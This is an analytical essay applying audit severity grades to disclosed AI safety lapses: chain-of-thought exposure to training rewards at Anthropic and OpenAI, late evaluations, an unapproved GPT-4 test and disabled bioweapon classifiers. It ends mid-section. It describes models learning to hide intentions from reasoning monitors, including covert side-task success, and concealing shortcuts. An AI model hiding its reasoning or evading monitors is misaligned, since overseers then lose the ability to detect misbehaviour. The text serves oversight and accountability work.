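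Suppose that a developer requires a second person to review every status change in its registry. An auditor finds that nobody reviewed six of the last 40 changes. The assessor could follow the failure like this:

1. **The purpose of the review.** Only models that the committee has approved should carry the mark "approved". If someone compared the registry with the committee's minutes every day, the marks might still be reliable. At this company, nobody does.
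2. **Normal operations.** If the registry crashed, releases would stop and everyone would notice. A wrong "approved" mark lets a release go ahead smoothly, so nobody has a reason to look.
3. **The control that depends on it.** The release software refuses any version without the mark. It works as designed, but it would now accept an untested version with a wrong mark.
4. **What else stands in the way.** Before launch, the company compares the file it is about to release with the file it tested, as Gomez and colleagues suggest.

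Before counting the comparison as a strong compensating control, the assessor has to find out where the company gets the tested file's digital fingerprint. If the fingerprint comes from the registry, someone who wrongly marks a version as tested may also have entered that version's fingerprint. The file would then match the record, and the untested version would pass both checks because both rely on the registry.

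In that case, the missing reviews could be a material weakness, because the developer's most capable model goes through the same registry. If the testing team keeps the fingerprints in a separate record that the registry's users can't change, the grade could be lower. Sakharov describes a similar separation at ATLAS, one of the collider's large detectors. A safety system there can put equipment into a safe state independently of the system that runs the detector day to day.

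Evaluation software needs the same treatment, and its most worrying failures are the ones testers may not notice. The Institute of Internal Auditors gives the example of a manager who reviews a computer-generated report. The manager will notice if the report never arrives, but may not notice if some figures are wrong. Likewise, testers will notice if the evaluation software crashes, but if a bug makes it skip a third of the questions that a dangerous model would answer well, they may see only a reassuringly low score.

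An incorrect test score goes to the people who choose the safeguards, the writers of the risk report, the internal reviewers and the committee. These groups give the company fewer than four separate chances to catch the mistake if they all rely on that score. The assessor should therefore check whether anyone looked at the model's answers or ran a test with different software.

### Safeguards found after the fact

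After a control fails, people at the company have a reason to look for another one that would have caught the problem, especially if they want a lower severity grade. In a large company, they can usually find something, such as a researcher's informal testing of the model or the security team's reading of some of the logs. Some of these may be real safeguards, but a list compiled after a failure tends to include anything that sounds helpful.

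Another control usually counts only if someone has tested it. The nine accounting firms require testing for both compensating controls and redundant controls, which serve the same purpose as the failed one. The Institute of Internal Auditors says that assessors must find a compensating control effective before they rely on it.

The PCAOB doesn't require auditors to test redundant controls unless redundancy is itself one of the company's goals. That saves work, but a backup may then have no test record when the main control fails. An AI developer could avoid this problem by deciding in advance which control backs up which, and testing both.

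If the company hasn't done that, the assessor can still test the monitoring after the lapse. But a test in June could overstate how well the monitoring worked during the lapse, because staff may have improved it after they discovered the skipped test in May. It would be better to restore the settings from those nine days and run the monitor on sample conversations it has never seen. If the company didn't keep those settings, the assessor has little basis for lowering the grade.

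The assessor also has to avoid counting a compensating control twice. The nine firms tell auditors not to reduce the adjusted exposure for such a control, because auditors consider it in a separate step. The chain of probabilities for a dangerous release already includes the monitoring in its last factor, the chance that all the other controls miss the danger. An assessor who has lowered that factor because of the monitoring can't lower the grade again for the same reason.

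The nuclear guide describes a useful routine for testing components that back each other up. Operators test one component at a time, and if it fails, they test its partner immediately. Until they do, they can't tell whether the failure is isolated or shared. Similarly, an auditor who discovers a skipped capability test could test the monitoring the same day, before anyone has time to adjust it. If the monitoring fails too, the assessor has to grade both deficiencies and consider how severe they are together.

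## Adding up minor lapses across releases

Auditors of financial controls also have to judge faults in combination. Suppose some large payments at the payments company go out without a second approval, and nobody has compared the ledger with the bank statement since March. Each fault looks tolerable alone because the other control would probably catch a wrong payment, but when both controls fail, nothing is left to catch it.

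### What the accounting rule combines

Under a note to paragraph 65 of the PCAOB's AS 2201, auditors must consider deficiencies together when they affect the same significant account or disclosure, the same assertion, or the same component of internal control. An account is a line such as cash or inventory. An assertion is a claim a company makes through its accounts, for example that the inventory exists or that the list of debts is complete. A component is a broad part of the control system, such as how the company assesses its risks or checks its own controls.

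According to the note, several deficiencies in one account "increase the likelihood of misstatement", so together they can form a material weakness even if each is less severe. The note doesn't set a number at which this happens or include an instruction to add up every deficiency found. A company with 40 small, unrelated deficiencies could therefore keep its clean opinion, even though two in the same account could be enough for another company to lose it.

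AI safety lapses can't be grouped by financial account, so they need other groupings. Four seem useful, each for a different question.

| Lapses with the same... | What the assessor asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Could these lapses together let this model out? | Testers dropped a technique, and the reviewers had an hour to read the results |
| Danger | How well do the company's controls block this harm? | A skipped biological test on one model, a broken biological filter on another |
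| Control | Does this control work? | The committee voted before the results arrived on three of ten models |
| Root cause | What else could this cause break? | One team's faulty software disabled two safeguards |

A single lapse can belong to all four groups. For instance, the skipped biological test is part of the record of one release, of the company's defences against biological weapons, and of its testing in general.

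### Lapses that line up in one release

Suppose that a capability test, an internal review and a classifier stand between a dangerous model and its users. Each misses the danger 10% of the time when it works properly, and they fail independently. If staff skip *k* of the three, the chance that the danger gets past the rest is

$$P = 0.1^{\,3-k}$$

The chance that harm gets past all three controls is 0.1% if none has lapsed, 1% if one has, 10% if two have, and 100% if all three have. When all three have lapsed, an assessor who grades each lapse separately, assuming the other two controls worked, will put each at 1% and add them up to 3%, when the correct figure is 100%.

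Lapses compound like this only if they lie on the same route to harm. A missing biological test and a broken phishing filter on the same model, for example, don't make each other worse. An assessor who groups lapses by release should therefore also sort them by type of harm. This sorting matters more when people attack the model, because they look for the one customer account or language in which the gaps coincide.

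### Small chances over many releases

Across releases, the chances accumulate more slowly. If a recurring lapse leaves a 1% chance of an unreviewed dangerous release each time, the chance of at least one in ten releases is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

A single lapse of this kind would be borderline for serious harm under the thresholds suggested earlier (10% for limited harm and 1% for serious harm), and ten together would be far above the 1% threshold.

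The calculation assumes that the releases are independent. If the danger instead depends on one shared flaw, so that either all ten releases are dangerous or none are, the chance of at least one dangerous release is only 1%, but in that event the company would have ten dangerous models out at once. The expected number of dangerous releases is 0.1 in both cases.

The total also depends on when the assessor starts counting. If each release carries a 1% chance of loss, the combined chance passes 16% at the eighteenth release, and 16% is where the auditors in Harrison and Tomassini's survey stopped calling a loss remote. Any developer that keeps releasing models will eventually reach that level. A combination rule therefore needs a period, such as the last 12 months, and the company should set it before anyone knows which lapses it will contain. The assessor must still count an older lapse while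 the model is in use, and must count it permanently if the company published the weights.

### Repetition as evidence

The 9.6% figure is calculated as if the failure rate were known. But every lapse is evidence about the rate, and several lapses in the same control suggest that the assessor's first estimate was too low.

Statisticians often handle this with a *beta distribution*, which describes a belief about an unknown rate. A belief written as Beta(1, 19) carries about as much weight as having already watched 20 releases with one lapse among them, so its average is 1 in 20, or 5%. To update it, the assessor adds the real releases to the imaginary ones. After three lapses in ten releases, the average becomes

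$$\frac{1 + 3}{20 + 10} \approx 13\%$$

The chance of at least one more lapse in the next ten releases rises from 34% to 71%. If the 1% chance per release depended on the old lapse rate, it rises in proportion, to about 2.7%. The chance over ten releases then rises from the original estimate of 9.6% to roughly 24%.

The result depends on how confident the assessor was in the initial estimate. Someone who started with Beta(5, 95) also expected a 5% rate, but with the confidence of 100 releases, and would raise the estimate only to about 7%. A company that wants a low grade therefore has a reason to insist that its process was excellent from the start, and it should have to show what evidence supports that much confidence. A control that truly lapsed 5% of the time would produce three or more lapses in only about one of every 90 sets of ten releases.

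### Combination rules in other industries

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for organisations that certify companies' management systems, also has a rule for adding up minor lapses. It covers certification of the AI management systems described in ISO/IEC 42001, among others. Auditors classify departures from a standard as minor or major nonconformities, but several minor ones that concern the same requirement or issue "could demonstrate a systemic failure and thus constitute a major nonconformity". The certifier can accept a plan to fix a minor nonconformity, but it must verify that a major one has been fixed before granting the certificate.

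Inspectors of medicine factories in the European Union and in PIC/S, an international group of medicine inspectorates, grade deficiencies as critical, major or "other". Under the European definition, several "other" deficiencies "may together represent a major deficiency", and the inspector should explain the combination and report it as major. Because an explanation is needed, an inspector cannot reach the higher grade just by counting deficiencies.

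The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts inspection findings together when deciding how to respond to problems at a power plant. It rates each finding green, white, yellow or red. For many findings, the colour depends on how much the fault raises the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. Green means an increase of less than one in a million, and red means more than one in 10,000. The NRC then enters the findings in its *Action Matrix*, a table whose columns range from routine inspection to an order to shut down. Since a revision in the mid-2010s, three white findings in the same area of safety, or one yellow finding, have been enough to put a plant in the third column. The fourth column, headed "Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone", covers plants with problems that affect several areas or last a long time.

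Green findings don't move a plant across the matrix, however many there are, but the NRC tracks patterns among them separately. Inspectors tag findings with the habit behind them, such as poor record-keeping or failure to follow procedures. If enough findings within a year share a tag, the NRC treats them as a theme and raises it with the plant's operator.

| Rule | What counts | Over what period | How a finding drops out |
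|---|---|---|---|
| AS 2201 | Deficiencies in the same account, assertion or component | Whatever exists at the year-end date | The company fixes it and shows that the fix works before that date |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Minor nonconformities on the same requirement or issue | No fixed period, but audits take place at least yearly in a three-year cycle | Auditors check the correction at the next audit |
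| EU and PIC/S | "Other" deficiencies that together look major | Mainly one inspection, with a check on problems from the last | Inspectors accept the correction |
| NRC Action Matrix | White, yellow and red findings, by area of safety | Four quarters, for most of the matrix's history | The period ends and inspectors have confirmed the repair |

The nuclear rule is the hardest to dispute after the fact, because nobody has to judge whether three findings "could demonstrate" something. Its weakness is that the result depends entirely on the line between green and white findings. The ISO and European rules catch a long run of trivial lapses, but inspectors could easily disagree about how long the run must be.

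Four quarters may also be the wrong period for an AI developer that releases six models in one year and two in the next. A finding could instead stay in the count until the company has repaired the control and the repair has worked in the next comparable release, so that findings would not expire just because the company released few models that year.

### Reasoning exposed to the reward at Anthropic

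A series of accidents at Anthropic is a good test of these rules, because the same control failed on one model after another and each failure looked fairly small.

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer, and monitors read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a program scores the model's attempts at a task, called *episodes*, and the developer adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. If the scoring program has access to the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not it reflects what the model is about to do. The control is to withhold the reasoning from the scoring program.

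Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that this control had failed during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error gave the scoring code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

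Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, counts three exposures in its critique *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, and the 8% error was the last to come to light. In the earliest, Opus 4's reasoning was open to scoring, apparently because the company's priorities on avoiding this were unclear. A separate technical error then exposed less than 0.01% of samples from Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of its training.

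*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a passage from Anthropic's August risk report that gives leak rates for six models, from 0.2% of episodes for Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Mythos Preview. The most recent models on the list, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both have a rate of 2.7%. These figures are lower bounds. Anthropic admitted that it had believed almost all the leaks were gone, "only to discover additional sources".

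The 5.1% for Mythos Preview and the earlier 8% probably measure different things. In April the company counted all the episodes that the error affected, while in August it counted exposed episodes "that were trained on". Developers don't necessarily train on every episode they generate. A downward correction of the 8% would be odd, since the company had found more leaks in the meantime. An assessor should ask for both counts for every model, because otherwise a change of definition could look like an improvement.

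The August figures also suggest that the shared error was much smaller in Opus 4.6 than in Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* gives 8% for each of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but in April Anthropic gave that figure only for Mythos Preview. The 0.2% figure for Opus 4.6 is too far below 8% for the definition to explain the whole gap.

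### How much the exposure mattered

In April, Anthropic was unsure whether the error had changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thought it plausible that the error had made the model better at keeping secrets. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can finish a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. In transcripts with long reasoning, the success rate had risen from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8%. By August, according to thezvi, the company believed that the exposure had made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less informative to monitors, although it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful.

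The damage may also carry over to later models. Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from older ones, and Redwood Research warns that a new model could inherit reasoning that hides things. Similarly, in accounting, an error in last year's closing balance becomes an error in this year's opening balance, even if staff make no new mistakes.

Redwood's main complaint is that Anthropic should have changed its development process after the small error in Opus 4.6 so that reasoning could not leak again. Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken someone a few hours, and that building a check to catch most faulty training tasks before use would have taken a couple of weeks of work. These estimates are rough, since Redwood calls its account of what went wrong inside the company wild speculation.

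Redwood also says it doesn't take the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic relied little on the readability of its models' reasoning when arguing that they were safe, Redwood notes, so protecting that readability was not a top priority. This is supported by the April document, which says that monitoring a model's reasoning is generally an unreliable way to tell whether the model is attempting something harmful.

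The caveat seems weaker for the August report. According to thezvi, the report's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, partly because they are bad at reasoning without showing it. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Evidence about what models reveal in their reasoning therefore supports a good part of the argument, and the exposure makes that evidence less trustworthy.

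### What 100 samples would have caught

Redwood suggests that someone could have looked at 100 random examples of what the scoring program received. If a fraction *p* of episodes leak, the chance that at least one of *n* samples shows the leak is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A check of 100 samples has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing a fault that occurs 8% of the time. If the fault occurs 0.01% of the time, the same check has only a 1% chance of finding it. The table applies this calculation to the rates that Anthropic disclosed and to the 0.1% that the company now hopes to stay below, according to a news story carried by Webull.

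| Case | Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples show it | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April count | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| Mythos Preview, August count | 5.1% | 99.5% | 58 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% | 213 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% | about 1,100 |
| Opus 4.6, August count | 0.2% | 18% | about 1,500 |
| Anthropic's new target | 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |
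| Opus 4.6, earlier error | 0.01% at most | 1% | about 30,000 |

The check would work only if the person reading the samples knew that the reasoning shouldn't be there. Redwood thinks a misunderstanding about this may have been part of the problem. It also notes that a company may not have a representative set of training tasks until it has trained a model on them, so the first model is harder to protect than later ones.

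Random sampling is also not the best way to find this kind of fault. The April error was confined to particular types of task, and a bug in a task's scoring code often affects every episode of that task. If so, reading one sample from each task would find the bug even if the task supplied a tiny share of the episodes. For larger checks, Redwood proposes changing only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and rerunning the scoring program. If the score changes by more than its usual random variation, the program must have access to the reasoning.

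An assessor can use the table to judge how bad the lapse was. Missing a 0.01% leak is compatible with a careful process, but missing the 8% leak in Mythos Preview suggests that nobody was performing even a basic check. That is a design failure, because the control had no step for confirming that it worked.

### The same accident at OpenAI

OpenAI made the same mistake as Anthropic. During some of the training of its recent models, the models used as graders saw the reasoning of the models being trained. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI discovered this by building a system to detect such exposure automatically and scanning past training runs with it.

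The harm from exposing a model's reasoning to the scoring program depends partly on what the program rewards. If a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to what the model writes in its reasoning, the model could avoid the penalty by taking shortcuts without mentioning them there. A monitor reading the reasoning would then report better behaviour, even though the model had only stopped admitting to the shortcuts.

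That would be a bad case because the penalty would apply to what a monitor looks for. Anthropic's April error exposed the reasoning to scoring programs for ordinary tasks, where the model may have gained less reward by not mentioning misconduct.

An auditor would grade lapses at two companies separately, since each company is responsible for its own controls. But an accident at one is still relevant to the starting estimate for the other. Two leading developers are known to have exposed reasoning by mistake, so a starting estimate of a 5% chance of such a mistake per model is probably too low for both.

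### Grading the series

Under the ISO rule, these minor nonconformities together become a major one. The exposures all break the same requirement, and they continued after the company thought it had fixed the problem, which is a systemic failure by almost any reading. A medicine inspector would probably also choose "major", as they would for a factory that reported a fault, corrected it, and had it again at the next inspection.

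The NRC's method gives a less certain answer, because a small disagreement about the colour of each exposure makes a large difference to the outcome. If the assessor rates them all green, on the ground that Anthropic relied little on this evidence, the matrix counts none of them and they appear only as a theme. If the assessor rates those for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 white, the company moves to the third column and gets much closer inspection.

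Under the accounting rule, the assessor can combine the exposures because they concern the same control, but they justify a more severe grade only if together they leave a reasonable possibility of an unreviewed dangerous release. Leaked reasoning can lead to such a release only indirectly, by weakening the monitoring and tests that depend on honest reasoning, so the assessor has to trace its effect through those controls.

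The result for April is probably a significant deficiency. The exposure was large and the company's board needed to know about it, but the release decision rested mostly on other evidence. By August, there is a reasonable case for a material weakness. The damage to monitoring looked more serious, the safety argument relied on what models reveal in their reasoning, and earlier repairs had missed some of the leaks. A prudent official told for the third time that the leaks were nearly gone might well not be satisfied, which would be an indicator of a material weakness under the accounting standard. However, other evidence, such as tests of the models' behaviour, might have been enough to support the same safety conclusion.

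In April, Anthropic assessed together the errors it had found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It concluded that they posed no significant safety risk at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but wrote that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". Like the PCAOB's grouping by component, this judgment treats errors in different places as signs of one weakness. It also implies that the same errors should get a higher grade in more capable models. According to thezvi, the August report covers an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, so a higher grade may soon be warranted.

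### One failure or eight

The size of the series depends on what the assessor counts. Redwood's three incidents affected four models in total. The models that Anthropic added in August bring the total to eight: Opus 4, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An assessor could get a larger number by counting every faulty training task.

Each of these counts is correct, but they serve different purposes. Counting by model is reasonable for judging whether the control works, because each new model is another chance for it to fail. To estimate how many repairs the company needs, it is better to count causes. One technical error that affects three models is one deficiency with three deviations, and listing it as three deficiencies would make the company look worse without adding information.

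The unit also affects the updating calculation. All six models in the August list had some exposure. Starting from Beta(1, 19), six failures in six models raise the average to 27%. If the assessor treats Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one case because they share a rate, and Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview as another because they shared an error, four failures in four cases raise it to 21%. Both figures seem too low for the next model. When a control has failed every time, the most likely explanation is a persistent cause, which the formula can't represent because it treats each model as a separate draw. The assessor should expect another failure until the company shows that the cause is gone.

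Splitting can also work in the company's favour. A manager could present a 1.4% leak, a 0.27% leak and a 2.7% leak as three unrelated bugs in three products, each too small to report to the board. This is like splitting a $90,000 payment in two to stay under an approval limit. A simple test is to grade the failures once as a single event and once as a combination of parts. If the grades differ, the division is affecting the result, and the assessor has to justify it.

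Double counting is harder to notice. Suppose an assessor raises the estimated failure rate because a lapse has happened three times, gives the control a higher grade because of the new rate, and then raises the grade another step because the lapse is a "repeat". Both increases in the grade rest on the same fact. The board makes a similar mistake when one exposure contributes to poor grades for the release, the danger and the control, and it adds up the three grades as if they were separate problems. It would be better to report the combination as one finding, list the individual lapses under it, and give it the highest grade that any of the groupings supports.

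### Failing to fix a known fault

An assessor can count both how often a fault occurred and how the company responded once it knew, without double counting, because the two are evidence of different things. Repeated lapses are evidence that a control doesn't work. If managers knew this and didn't fix it, that is evidence about how they handle controls in general, and they are responsible for all the others too.

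Under the PCAOB's 2004 standard, a significant deficiency was a strong indicator of a material weakness if it remained uncorrected a reasonable time after the auditor reported it. The PCAOB dropped this indicator when it rewrote the standard in 2007. Managers must still tell the auditor in writing which, if any, of the deficiencies reported in earlier audits remain unresolved.

An assessor would need dates to apply the idea to Anthropic. If a model was already in training when the company discovered the April error, it may have been too late to prevent the exposure, so it shouldn't count as a failure to fix. Exposure in a training run that began two months later could count. The disclosed rates alone can't distinguish these cases. They fall from 5.1% for Mythos Preview to 1.4% for Opus 4.7 and 0.27% for Opus 4.8, which looks like a repair taking effect, but then rise to 2.7% for Fable 5 and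 Mythos 5.

There is also disagreement about what counts as the same fault. Anthropic could say that it fixed each leak it found and that the later ones had new causes. Redwood's view is that the first leak should have led to a general check that would catch any leak, whatever its cause. Redwood has the better argument, because the control is meant to keep reasoning away from the scoring program, and blocking one route doesn't achieve that. Still, a leak with a new cause deserves somewhat more leniency than one with a cause that has recurred.

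A strict rule on repeats could discourage companies from looking for faults. OpenAI found its exposures because it searched its old training runs, and a developer that never searched would have a shorter list. The extra severity should therefore depend on what the company did after it learned of a fault, and old faults it finds by searching shouldn't count as repeats.

An assessor could confirm the new target of 0.1% with 95% confidence by checking about 3,000 randomly chosen episodes and finding no leak, which is easy for an automated test and tedious for a person. But the small error in Opus 4.6 exposed less than a tenth of that share, and Redwood Research thought that even this could have affected the model's behaviour because it came near the end of training. A company could meet the target and still have a leak that matters, so the assessor should also check when in training the remaining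 exposures occurred.

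## A trial scale applied to disclosed failures

Grading Anthropic's leaks meant using accounting terms without a scale written for AI. Accounting bodies faced a similar problem when they wrote severity grades for controls unrelated to financial statements.

### Grades for other objectives

COSO, a committee of five American accounting and finance associations, publishes the framework that most US public companies use to judge their controls. Its 2013 edition covers an organisation's objectives in operations and legal compliance as well as reporting. Under this framework, a *major deficiency* is a deficiency, or combination of deficiencies, that severely reduces the likelihood that the organisation can achieve its objectives. An organisation with a major deficiency can't call its controls effective. (Where a regulator has set its own grades, as for financial reporting, COSO tells companies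 to use those instead.)

An AI developer could adopt this definition now by making "no unreviewed dangerous release" one of its objectives. But the wording doesn't suit rare disasters. Suppose a failed control raises the yearly chance of such a release from 1% to 5%. The release is now five times as likely, but the likelihood of achieving the objective has fallen only from 99% to 95%, which hardly anyone would call a severe reduction. "Reasonable possibility" works better for AI safety because it refers to the chance of a bad outcome.

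The PCAOB used COSO's idea in QC 1000, a standard it adopted in 2024 on how audit firms manage the quality of their own work. Roughly, a *QC deficiency* is a flaw in a firm's quality control that makes the firm less likely to meet one of its quality objectives. A *major QC deficiency* is an unrepaired deficiency, or combination of them, that severely reduces that likelihood. The firm must presume a major deficiency in some cases, such as when an unrepaired flaw in its leadership affects the environment for the whole quality control system. Each year, the firm must evaluate its quality control as of September 30 and report the result to the PCAOB.

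This is probably the closest precedent for AI safety. An audit firm fears that its experts will follow the procedure, sign the report and still be wrong, and that is also the hardest kind of unreviewed dangerous release to detect. However, QC 1000 has no track record yet, because the PCAOB postponed its effective date from December 2025 to December 15, 2026. The major grade also counts only deficiencies still unrepaired on the evaluation date, which suits AI releases as poorly as the year-end date in AS 2201 does.

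### A scale to try out

The illustrative scale in the table combines the accounting grades with the adaptations for AI proposed so far. No regulator or developer has adopted it.

| | Deficiency | Significant deficiency | Material weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | The control may fail to stop or detect an unreviewed dangerous release in time | Less severe than a material weakness, but the board should know about it | There is a reasonable possibility of an unreviewed dangerous release |
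| Magnitude test | None | None | At least limited harm |
| Likelihood test | None | Catastrophic harm: only one other safeguard stood in the way. Otherwise, judgment | Limited harm: 10% over 12 months. Serious harm: 1%. Catastrophic harm: no other safeguard stood in the way |
| Indicators | None present | The lowest grade available if there is one | The presumed grade if there is one |
| Who must be told | The executive in charge of safety | The board too, in writing | The public too |

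The magnitude is the worst harm that the failed control is meant to prevent on that model. *Limited* harm might be a wave of fraud, and *serious* harm might include a few deaths. Harm is *catastrophic* above the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion in California's SB 53. If nobody knows what the model can do, the assessor assumes the worst level that sound evidence hasn't ruled out.

For catastrophic harm, the assessor counts the other safeguards instead of estimating a probability. A safeguard counts only if it would qualify as a compensating control and someone has tested it. The count is crude, since one excellent safeguard may be better than two poor ones, but people can check it against records.

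Four findings serve as indicators, adapted from the accounting standard:

- A senior manager knowingly bypassed the control.
- The developer had to correct a safety conclusion it had already published.
- Outsiders found a serious problem that the developer's own controls would have missed.
- The board didn't oversee the process effectively.

An indicator carries more weight on the trial scale than under AS 2201. It rules out the lowest grade, and an assessor who grades the failure below a material weakness must explain why in writing. The "prudent officials" test comes last and can only raise the grade. The assessor also notes, separately from the grade, whether the company could still undo the release.

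### Anthropic's late evaluations

In October 2024, Anthropic published a new version of its safety framework and listed ways it had fallen short of the first one. It had finished a set of evaluations three days late. Its rules hadn't made clear where staff should note changes to "placeholder" evaluations, the provisional tests it used until it had better ones. On some tests, the model might have performed slightly better if Anthropic had used standard techniques, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

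Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It had used the three extra days to improve the evaluations, the tests that replaced the placeholders were more accurate, and the results were still far enough from the thresholds.

The delay is the easiest of the three failures to grade. Anthropic's first framework called for tests at least every three months, so a delay of three days extended the interval by about 3%. If a model had, hypothetically, a 2% chance of crossing a threshold within three months, the extra days would have raised that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Unless the tests were late repeatedly, the delay is a deviation and doesn't need a grade.

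The unclear rule about recording changes is a design deficiency, because even careful staff couldn't follow it reliably. By itself, it could hardly lead to the release of a dangerous model.

The missing techniques matter more, because capability tests guard against catastrophic harm. Anthropic's reassurance is also a little circular, because the evidence that the model was far from the thresholds came partly from tests that may have understated the model's abilities.

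The assessor can avoid this circularity by checking how far the score was from the threshold. If the missing techniques would have raised the score by five points and the threshold was 30 points away, the mistake made no difference to the conclusion. If the threshold was six points away, the assessor couldn't rule out catastrophic harm and would have to look for other safeguards. The best evidence would come from rerunning the tests with the missing techniques, which is cheap compared with training a model.

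The assessor then considers the lapses together. The delay is largely unrelated to the others, but the recording rule and the missing techniques weaken the same control. If nobody recorded how a test had changed, a later reviewer may not be able to tell what the score should have been. A strict grader could call this combination a significant deficiency, particularly if the margin was narrow. None of the four indicators seems to apply.

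If Anthropic's description is accurate, the most fitting grade is a deficiency. The main disagreement would be over the words "slightly" and "sufficiently far", and Anthropic could settle it by giving the assessor the scores.

Anthropic concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it had to track its compliance better. It also extended the testing interval to six months, arguing that frequent deadlines led to rushed work. Better tracking repairs a weakness, and a longer interval may also be sensible. But the longer interval makes future delays less likely to appear in the record even if the testing doesn't improve, so an assessor should judge it by how fast models are changing.

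### The GPT-4 test in India

Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major models before release. According to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, the board had not approved this test.

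Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first told the newspaper that the tests in India hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article came out, he said Microsoft had looked further and found that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He confirmed that the safety board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand, and said it approved them later. OpenAI's statement for the article defended the company's safety record in general terms.

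Microsoft has admitted that people used the model before the board reviewed it, so that fact is no longer in dispute. If the board's rules covered small tests, an assessor would treat this as a failure of operation. The assessor would start by presuming a deficiency, as the nine accounting firms do for controls that operate less often than daily.

The magnitude is harder to judge. In hindsight, GPT-4 was nowhere near able to help someone kill thousands of people, and millions have used it without a catastrophe. But nobody had that evidence in 2022, and an approval that the board skipped couldn't provide it. One grader might say experts already understood GPT-4's predecessors well enough to rule out catastrophic harm, and would apply the 1% threshold for serious harm. Another might say GPT-4 was too large a jump for them to rule it out, and would count the other safeguards.

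Outsiders can see only some of those safeguards. Microsoft hosted the model and could switch it off, and the small scale of the tests made misuse less likely. OpenAI had also started its own safety work on GPT-4, but an assessor would need to know whether the version in India included that work. The board's later approval doesn't count as a safeguard, because people had already used the model by then. The approval is some evidence that the model was harmless, but a board may also find it awkward to reject a test that has already happened.

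The grade depends most on why the approval was missing:

| What happened | Grade |
|---|---|
| The rules exempted small tests, or didn't mention them | Deficiency of design, or a significant deficiency if the exemption covered OpenAI's strongest model |
| Staff thought that someone else had asked the board | Significant deficiency |
| A senior manager knew that the approval was missing and went ahead | Material weakness, unless the assessor can justify a lower grade |

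Published accounts don't settle which row is right. But two later events make the lowest grade difficult to defend.

One is that OpenAI's directors apparently learned of the test by accident. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that an OpenAI employee mentioned it to a director in a hallway after a board meeting of about six hours, and that neither Sam Altman, the chief executive, nor Greg Brockman, then the board's chair, had brought it up in the meeting. Directors can't oversee a control if they don't hear that it has failed, so an assessor who accepts this account could reasonably conclude that oversight was ineffective, which is an indicator of a material weakness. The fault, however, would lie with whoever withheld the information from the directors.

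The other is Microsoft's mistaken denial. Well over a year after the test, a company spokesman gave a newspaper the wrong answer about whose model Microsoft had used. The spokesman may have asked the wrong person. But if Microsoft had no reliable record of which model ran in which test, that is a second deficiency. It also makes the first one worse, because nobody could have noticed the missing approval by checking the records.

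A significant deficiency seems the most defensible grade on the public evidence, with a material weakness likely if an investigation confirms that managers knew. The release was small and mostly reversible. Two companies were also involved, and each could argue that getting the approval was the other's job. A joint control needs one named owner so that an assessor can tell who is responsible when it fails.

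### Eleven months without filters

The third case is much larger. Since May 2025, Anthropic has protected its stronger models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic's 2025 report on these safeguards described several layers, including real-time classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls. Some users need an exemption, for example to do legitimate biology. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed manual vetting of those users among its protections.

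Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that the classifiers had never run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the details. From May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges without the classifiers, and most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many vendors lacked screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat model.

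The cause was a flag intended for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer learned of the conversations a classifier would have blocked. In effect, Anthropic had given 50,000 people the exemption that it said in February required manual vetting.

#### What failed

Someone applied an internal flag to outside contractors, which is a failure of operation. The design was also at fault, because one setting could disable both a safeguard and the record that would show it was off, and the company had no check that the filters were running on every platform.

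Such a check could have been very simple. Anthropic could have sent each platform a harmless test request that the classifier was built to block, and raised an alarm if an answer came back. It could also have counted the flags from each platform, because no flags in eleven months on a platform with millions of conversations should have looked strange.

The failure also fits the definition of an unreviewed dangerous release better than it first appears. Anthropic had reviewed these models, but the review assumed safeguards that the contractors' versions didn't have, so the required review was wrong for those users.

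#### What else stood in the way

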